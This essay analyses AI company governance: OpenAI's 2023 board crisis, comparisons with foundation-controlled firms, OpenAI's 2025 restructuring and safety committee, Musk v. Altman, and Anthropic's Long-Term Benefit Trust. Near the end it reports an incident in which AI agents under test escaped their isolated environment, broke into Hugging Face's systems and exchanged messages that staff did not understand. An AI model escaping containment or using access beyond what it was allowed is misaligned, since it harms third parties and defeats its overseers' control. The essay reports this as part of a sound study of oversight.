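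Fried and Reiter believe this happened at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, apparently at least partly over safety concerns, and Altman came back anyway. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the most safety-minded people there, later left and founded competitors. OpenAI may have become less safe as a result. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors chosen by people with money at stake would have caused such a crisis.

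Karen Brenner of New York University's business school said at the time that the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally" (Fortune, 2023). Altman told Fridman that nonprofit directors "don't really answer to anyone but themselves", and that he would like OpenAI's board to answer to "the world as a whole" as far as practical.

One can argue that the employees supplied the missing check on the board. The directors were risking the company over accusations they would not explain, and 745 employees told them to stop. Those employees knew the business far better than the three part-time outsiders on the board did. When nearly everyone inside an organisation thinks the board's plan will destroy it, the board ought to find out why before acting.

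But the employees were a poor substitute for public accountability. They had not seen the evidence, no one had chosen them to represent humanity, and many stood to make a lot of money if Altman returned. Their revolt also left OpenAI with an unaccountable board in 2024, because the new directors were as free to choose their own successors as the old ones had been.

The evidence that the firing backfired is also weaker than it looks. Sutskever and Murati left after the board had lost. If the dismissal had lasted, Sutskever would have kept his board seat, and both might have stayed. The damage to safety that Fried and Reiter describe may therefore have come from Altman's return. If so, it is a reason to regret that the directors' decision failed, but it has little bearing on whether they should have had the power to make it.

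Fried and Reiter disclose two connections, neither of which undermines their argument. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper, and they thank Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's new board, for his comments.

### Right, but outmatched

The nonprofit lawyers Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz thought the press had concentrated on Altman when it should have concentrated on the charity and its purposes. They pointed out that most of the directors who removed him had no interest in the for-profit business. If the directors could no longer supervise him, or tell whether he was advancing the charity's purposes, they were "acting responsibly" in removing him. The lawyers added that the staff's letter might have meant more if the signers had not stood to profit from the company's valuation.

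They wrote this long before the 2026 trial, so they had to state it conditionally. Testimony since then, especially about the GPT-4 approvals and the startup fund, has mostly supported them. Altman still says he did not intend to deceive anyone, but the directors did not need to prove intent to conclude that they could not rely on what he told them.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave the jury a similar account of normal practice. He said that a nonprofit's board oversees the people who manage the organisation, and that one of its most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. The directors may properly dismiss a chief executive if they decide he is not advancing the mission. Schizer called it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. He also considered AI safety a core part of OpenAI's mission, which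 would make misleading statements about safety reviews especially serious.

His opinion has clear limits. The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour and that he estimated his total so far at $300,000 to $375,000. He had never testified as an expert before. He also did not investigate the facts Molo asked him to assume, some of which other witnesses contradicted, so he was describing what a board should do if those facts were true.

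On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson stressed that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need that knowledge to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities, which seems right. The nonprofit's stake in the business was by then worth an estimated $200 billion, and Jackson asked whether a lack of funds kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more if the board had done its job.

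Jackson's question was a reasonable reply to Schizer's criticism of the deals with Microsoft, but it has little bearing on the firing. The directors had complained that they could not trust the information they needed to supervise a business, not that the charity was poor, and $200 billion does not fix that. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. At the end of 2024 the company told her that it was dissolving her team, and she left.

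The board had good grounds to act and the law was on its side, but neither gave it a way to keep the staff. Aprill and colleagues expected that protecting the charity's interests against such large profits would be "a heroic task", and noted that the regulators who might help had depleted budgets. Their legal defence of the directors is compatible with the argument about superstakeholders, because a board can be entitled to make a decision, and even be correct, without being able to make it last.

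### Novo Nordisk and Ben & Jerry's

Foundations sometimes succeed in overruling a company's leaders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a charitable foundation, controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic. In 2025 the company's chief executive, and later most of its independent directors, left under pressure from the foundation, and neither change was reversed.

One advantage the Novo Nordisk Foundation had over OpenAI's nonprofit was that its aims depended on the company continuing to make money. Fried and Reiter list those aims as giving the company a stable basis and funding medical research, diabetes hospital work, and scientific and humanitarian causes. Other investors may dislike a particular decision, but they want roughly the same thing as the foundation. OpenAI's directors had to be willing to sacrifice profit, which gave investors a reason to fight them. In the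 United States, the charitable trust that controls the Hershey Company also depends on the company's profits. It has about 80% of the votes and chooses the directors, and its trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to a school.

The people involved also had less reason or ability to walk out together than OpenAI's staff did. A drug company's value lies largely in patents, factories and approved medicines, which remain when a chief executive leaves. In 2023 most of OpenAI's value lay in a few hundred people and what they would build next.

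Employees at Novo Nordisk also have a lawful way to object, because Danish law lets them elect one director for every two that the shareholders elect. This gives them some formal authority and warns the other directors early if the staff dislike a plan. OpenAI's employees had no vote, so they could make the board listen only by threatening to leave. Three senior people from the company sat on OpenAI's board in 2023, but none of them represented the staff, and the board was about to remove two of them.

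The separation between the foundation and the company may also have helped. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that critics of OpenAI point to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's fully independent board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises research suggesting that some distance between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps protect the mission. The same research finds that foundation-owned companies do fairly well financially, especially when the directors think of themselves as owners.

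Novo Nordisk is therefore a counterexample to the claim that nonprofit control always gives way, but it does not show whether a foundation could force a company to give up a very profitable product for the public good and make that decision last.

Ben & Jerry's is a closer test, and its independent board lost. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let that board protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. For about two decades they settled their disagreements privately. Then in July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes.

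The independent directors eventually lost their seats too. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a separate company, whose managers introduced a nine-year term limit that applied to directors already serving. According to Fried and Reiter, the chair and two others could no longer serve, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. Former directors are challenging the changes in court.

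The directors of Ben & Jerry's lost mainly because Unilever controlled operations and finance and could give the licensee what it needed without them. They were not beaten by a star chief executive, and the staff did not threaten to leave. OpenAI's directors had much broader formal authority. The two cases suggest that a mission-bound board can fail either because it lacks the legal power to carry out its decision or because it has that power but depends on people who refuse to go along.

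An ordinary company's board has an advantage over OpenAI's in a fight with a chief executive because its largest shareholders helped to choose it. If they agree with the dismissal, they can supply money and reassure the staff. OpenAI freed its directors from investors so that they could act against investors' wishes, but this also left the directors without any powerful group that had a reason to support them.

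### When a dismissal can last

Directors who care about a mission are vulnerable to a threat against the organisation that carries it out. Suppose they score each outcome by how well it serves the mission: 100 if the company stays intact under a new chief executive, 70 if the old one returns, and 10 if the staff leave together and continue the same work at a company with no such mission.

If *q* is the chance that the staff leave, keeping the dismissal is worth 100 − 90*q* on average, which is more than 70 only when *q* is below one third. Suppose instead that the staff would scatter, which would at least slow the race to build AGI, and the directors score that outcome at 40. Keeping the dismissal is then worth 100 − 60*q* on average, and they should keep it as long as *q* is below one half. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an offer like Microsoft's weakens the board's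 position in two ways. It makes a walkout more likely, and it lowers the highest chance of one that the board can accept.

The scores also depend on how bad the directors think the chief executive is. If his return would score only 5, they should refuse to take him back even if everyone is certain to leave. To that extent, Toner was right that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. But OpenAI's directors had not accused Altman of anything that bad, and they ended up negotiating over how to supervise him.

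Four conditions would make a board's decision much more likely to last:

- Someone else can lead the company, has agreed to do so, and has the support of enough senior managers. OpenAI's directors had Murati, who had not wanted Altman removed, and then Shear, whom the staff barely knew.
- The staff have no equally good offer elsewhere, or at least none that lets them move together. A few people will always find other jobs, but a board can survive that.
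- The company already has the money and computers it needs for the next year or so. If it depends on a sale that has not closed or a supplier that prefers the old chief executive, outsiders can undo the decision by waiting.
- The directors can publish reasons that employees will understand and can check. This requires evidence that does not depend on witnesses who want to stay hidden.

A board does not need all four conditions. With a trusted successor and plenty of cash, it might survive a poor explanation, since most employees would still have a working company to stay at. A good explanation helps less if employees believe the company will run out of money in a month. At OpenAI all four conditions were missing, so it is hard to say that the lack of any one of them decided the outcome.

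Directors can prepare for some of this. They can recruit a successor, gather documents and wait until a share sale has closed, although every extra week increases the risk that the chief executive finds out. They have much less control over what competitors offer the company's staff. The financial condition is also hard to meet at the largest AI companies, because they are always raising money for the next set of computers. A company that kept enough money in reserve to survive a walkout would probably have to grow more slowly than its rivals.

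Fear of a walkout can restrain a board even if nobody openly threatens one. Fried and Reiter expect that directors at a leading AI company may hesitate to stop a dangerous project because its engineers could take it to another firm or start their own. The chief executive may then never have to fight the board.

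## Would the safeguards adopted since 2023 let a board's decision stand?

OpenAI's nonprofit still controls the company, although a 2024 plan would have stopped it from overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised version, on conditions meant to keep the mission ahead of profit.

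The conditions make the nonprofit's formal authority clearer and harder to give away. They do much less to reduce the leverage of employees and business partners, which defeated the board in 2023.

### How the nonprofit controls the company now

The capped-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC, a *public benefit corporation*. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. OpenAI Group's stated purpose is the nonprofit's mission. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns.

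The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft got 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Employees and other investors hold the rest.

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. Class N gives the Foundation alone the power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The Foundation can also remove them. Both attorneys general used the word "sole" only for the power to appoint, so other stockholders may also have some way to remove a director, but the Foundation would choose the replacement. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's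 written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create most kinds of new stock that carry a vote on directors.

OpenAI can therefore sell new shares without weakening the Foundation's control. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation owned 26% of the remaining $730 billion, or about $190 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that this was 22.3% of the whole company.

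The Foundation's wealth gives its directors a new reason to hesitate before making a decision that could lower OpenAI's value. In 2023 the nonprofit held 2% of the operating company and would have gained mainly if profits had exceeded the investors' caps. Now a fall of one tenth in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $19 billion. Because the Foundation plans to spend its money on causes such as curing diseases, a director could have entirely charitable reasons to oppose halting a release.

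One of the attorneys general's conditions addresses this conflict by requiring OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. The Foundation is a stockholder, so on a plain reading the directors should also ignore its multibillion-dollar stake. The condition is much stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance the mission with stockholders' financial interests.

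But the rule would have allowed Sutskever's reason for changing sides in 2023, which was that the mission needed OpenAI to survive. A director who considered only the mission could reach the same conclusion.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation can appoint whomever it likes to OpenAI Group's board, and it has mostly appointed its own directors. In July 2026 it added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both its own board and OpenAI Group's. Nine of the Foundation's ten directors then sat on both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connected the appointments with a possible stock market listing in 2027.

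The conditions required a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, in addition to Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and had been one of the candidates the old board considered in 2023. He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign group's scorecard, noted that the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline but left only two of 11 directors outside the company's board.

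Christiano is unlikely to keep quiet about danger. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that there was now "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. The 2023 directors never told OpenAI's staff anything so direct.

Most of Christiano's fellow directors have business reasons to get along with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to the company or its market among the ten who served before he joined. Vélez, Vince and Adam D'Angelo run companies that buy OpenAI's services. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. The agreement with California requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but it lets that company's board decide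 who qualifies.

The overlap should let most of the Foundation's directors see more of the business than McCauley could, because they now attend the company's board meetings. But when the Foundation reviews something OpenAI Group's board has approved, nine of the 11 reviewers have already taken part in approving it.

### Stopping a release and dismissing a chief executive

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, has the clearest power to stop the company from acting. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. OpenAI Group had to sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety and security decisions. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive all the information its directors regularly get.

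The committee has used this power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is only a partial answer to this criticism, because OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

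The attorneys general did not secure a similar power to dismiss the chief executive. Schizer finds that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss him until October 2025, which suggests that doing so has since become harder. The Foundation could presumably still bring about a dismissal by replacing OpenAI Group's directors with people willing to dismiss him.

Even if a simple majority of the Foundation's board were enough, six of the 11 directors would have to agree, and Altman is one of the 11. Six directors would find it harder to keep their plan secret than the four who fired him in 2023 did. But if six directors from banking, medicine and AI research agreed that Altman had to go, employees could less easily blame the decision on a few outsiders who did not understand the company.

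OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", so it is also unclear whether the phrase covers firing a chief executive for misleading the board about safety reviews. If it does, the directors would have to ignore the dismissal's possible effect on the share price.

### Who can enforce the conditions

Jennings and Bonta can enforce the conditions, but the public cannot. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Disputes under California's agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. Bonta's office is entitled to meet directors of the nonprofit twice a year and senior managers of the company every quarter.

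The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material reduction in its Class N rights. The state can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement improves the board's position in a crisis. Its directors may still decide to give up the Class N shares, but they could not lawfully do so over a weekend under pressure from several hundred employees.

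However, the November 2023 settlement might not have broken any of these rules, because it changed the directors but left the nonprofit's mission and control of the company intact. Delaware requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", and replacing most of a board might qualify, but that requirement does not give Delaware the power to block the change.

The agreement likewise requires the Foundation to warn California before materially changing the committee's authority, but not before changing its members. A board that wanted a halted model released could leave the committee's powers unchanged and appoint more accommodating directors to it.

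### What *Musk v. Altman* settled

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and claimed that Altman and Brockman had secretly turned the charity into a way of making money. His main legal claim was breach of charitable trust, meaning the misuse of assets given for a charitable purpose. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status and Altman's removal from the board. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had no conditions attached and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

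The nine jurors who found that Musk had sued too late were only advising the judge, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their verdict the same day and said that substantial evidence supported it. On appeal, the higher court reviews her decision. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes Shari Diamond, a Northwestern University law professor who studies juries, as saying that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court.

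Musk said he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By late May his lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase of the trial on his antitrust claims, according to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. To revive the main case, he would first have to show that he had sued in time.

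Because a filing deadline ended the case, no court has ruled on whether OpenAI's founders and donors created a charitable trust, whether the restructuring breached it, or whether the nonprofit's control of the business is genuine enough to satisfy the law. "We haven't reached those substantive issues yet," Shubha Ghosh said in the Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, and he was not sure a court ever would reach them.

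The verdict also has no bearing on whether the board was right to fire Altman, which Musk had not asked the court to decide. If Musk had won, a donor could have persuaded a federal judge to remove OpenAI's chief executive from the board. Unless the appeal succeeds, a future board would depend almost entirely on two elected state officials for outside enforcement of the nonprofit's mission.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

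Anthropic set up a different arrangement in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's crisis. It is a public benefit corporation with no charity above it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company, elects some of its directors. The terms Anthropic announced that month called for five trustees, who would choose their own successors. Christiano was one of the first five and left in 2024 to work for the government.

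The Trust holds a special class of stock, much as the OpenAI Foundation does. The share of directors it elects was to grow over time and as Anthropic raised money, until it elected a majority. Investors and other stockholders would elect the rest, so the board would include people with a direct interest in the company's value. That would partly answer Fried and Reiter's objection to boards that choose their own members.

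A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required share was to rise as the Trust gained more seats. Anthropic said it included this override because the Trust was an experiment and might need correcting. Anthropic may have revised these terms since 2023.

Anthropic's trustees have some opportunity to address the public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress in five areas, including the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with commentary from the Trust. OpenAI's directors had nothing like this in 2023. But writing a few pages for a company report does little to prepare trustees to explain a sudden dismissal.

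Few other developers have adopted safeguards as extensive as either company's. A comparison of twelve developers' safety frameworks published in December 2025 found board-level oversight of risk in only three.

### If most of the staff threatened to leave again

Suppose OpenAI's safety committee halts a model that the company was counting on for much of next year's revenue, or the Foundation arranges the chief executive's dismissal. Within three days, most of the staff sign a letter promising to leave unless the directors reverse the decision. Suppose the same thing happens at Anthropic, where directors elected by the Trust make the decision.

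In either company, a decision to halt a release would probably stand more easily than a decision to fire the chief executive. Employees would keep their chief executive and colleagues, and in the short run they would lose mainly time and money. In 2023 they had a popular leader they could follow to another company. The lack of pushback that Kolter described fits this, but nothing suggests that the delays he described were costly. A year-long halt while competitors released similar models would be a much harder test.

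Neither company's structure makes it harder for employees to leave, but moving everybody together has become much more expensive. OpenAI now has about 4,500 employees, roughly six times as many as in November 2023. If hiring them all cost the same share of OpenAI's valuation as Microsoft estimated then, the bill would be nearly $250 billion.

Hardly any company could make that offer over a weekend. A competitor would more likely go after the few dozen researchers it most wanted. Losing them would still hurt OpenAI badly, but the thousands of others who signed a letter threatening to leave would have nowhere to go as a group. The directors would therefore have more reason to doubt the threat than they did in 2023. This protection comes from OpenAI's growth, not from any safeguard adopted since the crisis.

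The restructuring may have made employee equity a greater obstacle to a board's decision lasting. It removed the caps on what an employee's stake in OpenAI could be worth, so a decision that slows the company down could cost its staff more than before. The attorneys general's rule against considering stockholders' financial interests binds only directors, so employees can still consider their own.

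A stock market listing would remove one of the pressures of 2023, when employees were waiting for a single share sale that depended on who was chief executive. Once the usual restrictions after a listing ended, they could sell on any trading day. But they would also see from the share price, within minutes, how much the board's decision had cost them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive a listing.

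At Anthropic, stockholders have formal authority that OpenAI's investors lacked in 2023. If stockholders with enough votes opposed halting a release, they could lawfully weaken the Trust without anyone having to threaten a walkout. This lets them correct a foolish decision by the trustees without wrecking the company, but it is a serious weakness if the trustees are right and the stockholders overruling them are losing money.

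**Dependence on a cloud supplier.** OpenAI depends less on Microsoft than it did. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing (Fortune, 2025), so the board could look for computing elsewhere if Microsoft took the chief executive's side. But OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and it would need revenue to pay for them during a long halt. Microsoft can also use OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the arrival of AGI is verified, whichever comes first, so a team that moved there could still resume much of its old work.

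Anthropic buys computing from Amazon and Google, which are also investors in it. Having two suppliers makes it harder for either one alone to force the board to change a decision, but the Trust was not designed to deal with suppliers. If both companies opposed a decision, the trustees' right to elect directors would not help Anthropic replace the computing they provide.

OpenAI's clearest improvement, at least formally, is in access to information. The committee's chair is entitled to all the safety information that the company's directors receive, whereas Toner had to ask for the paperwork on GPT-4.

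However, he can only receive information the company has, and in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident it had been slow to understand. AI agents it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. As early as May, some staff had noticed agents exchanging messages but had not understood what this meant. Not For Private Gain, which reviewed the incident, could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier warning signs.

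The committee consists of part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The agreement with California obliges the company to give the nonprofit staff and resources without charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about how much is reasonable. The directors could therefore demand their own investigators at any time, but if they waited until they suspected the chief executive, he would learn of their suspicion from the request.

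Outside experts may help. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026 that four organisations, including the evaluation group METR, would examine its models and monitoring from the inside. The arrangements cover discussions with employees and publication of results. Unlike Murati's screenshots, such findings would be evidence a board could show to staff. They would be most useful for defending a decision to halt a release, because the assessors are studying AI systems, not the chief executive's honesty.

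Anthropic's trustees are further removed from management. They can learn a great deal from the directors they elect, but they do not run the company or sit on its board as a group. If those directors came to trust management too much, the trustees might be slow to notice.

OpenAI's directors can now ask an attorney general for help, and the attorneys general already know the company well. California has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. California can also fine a large AI developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework up to $1 million per violation, but that is a trivial sum for either company.

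Anthropic is not a charity, so no attorney general has the same responsibility for protecting its mission. Delaware lets stockholders with a large enough holding sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting its public purpose, but after a halted release, stockholders would be more likely to complain that the directors had put that purpose ahead of their returns.

An attorney general could help OpenAI's board most if someone tried to make it give up control of the company permanently. If the Foundation were about to sign away its Class N shares, an attorney general who heard about it could ask a court within days to stop it. But the attorney general could not make the staff come to work, or prevent tired directors from reinstating the chief executive and resigning.
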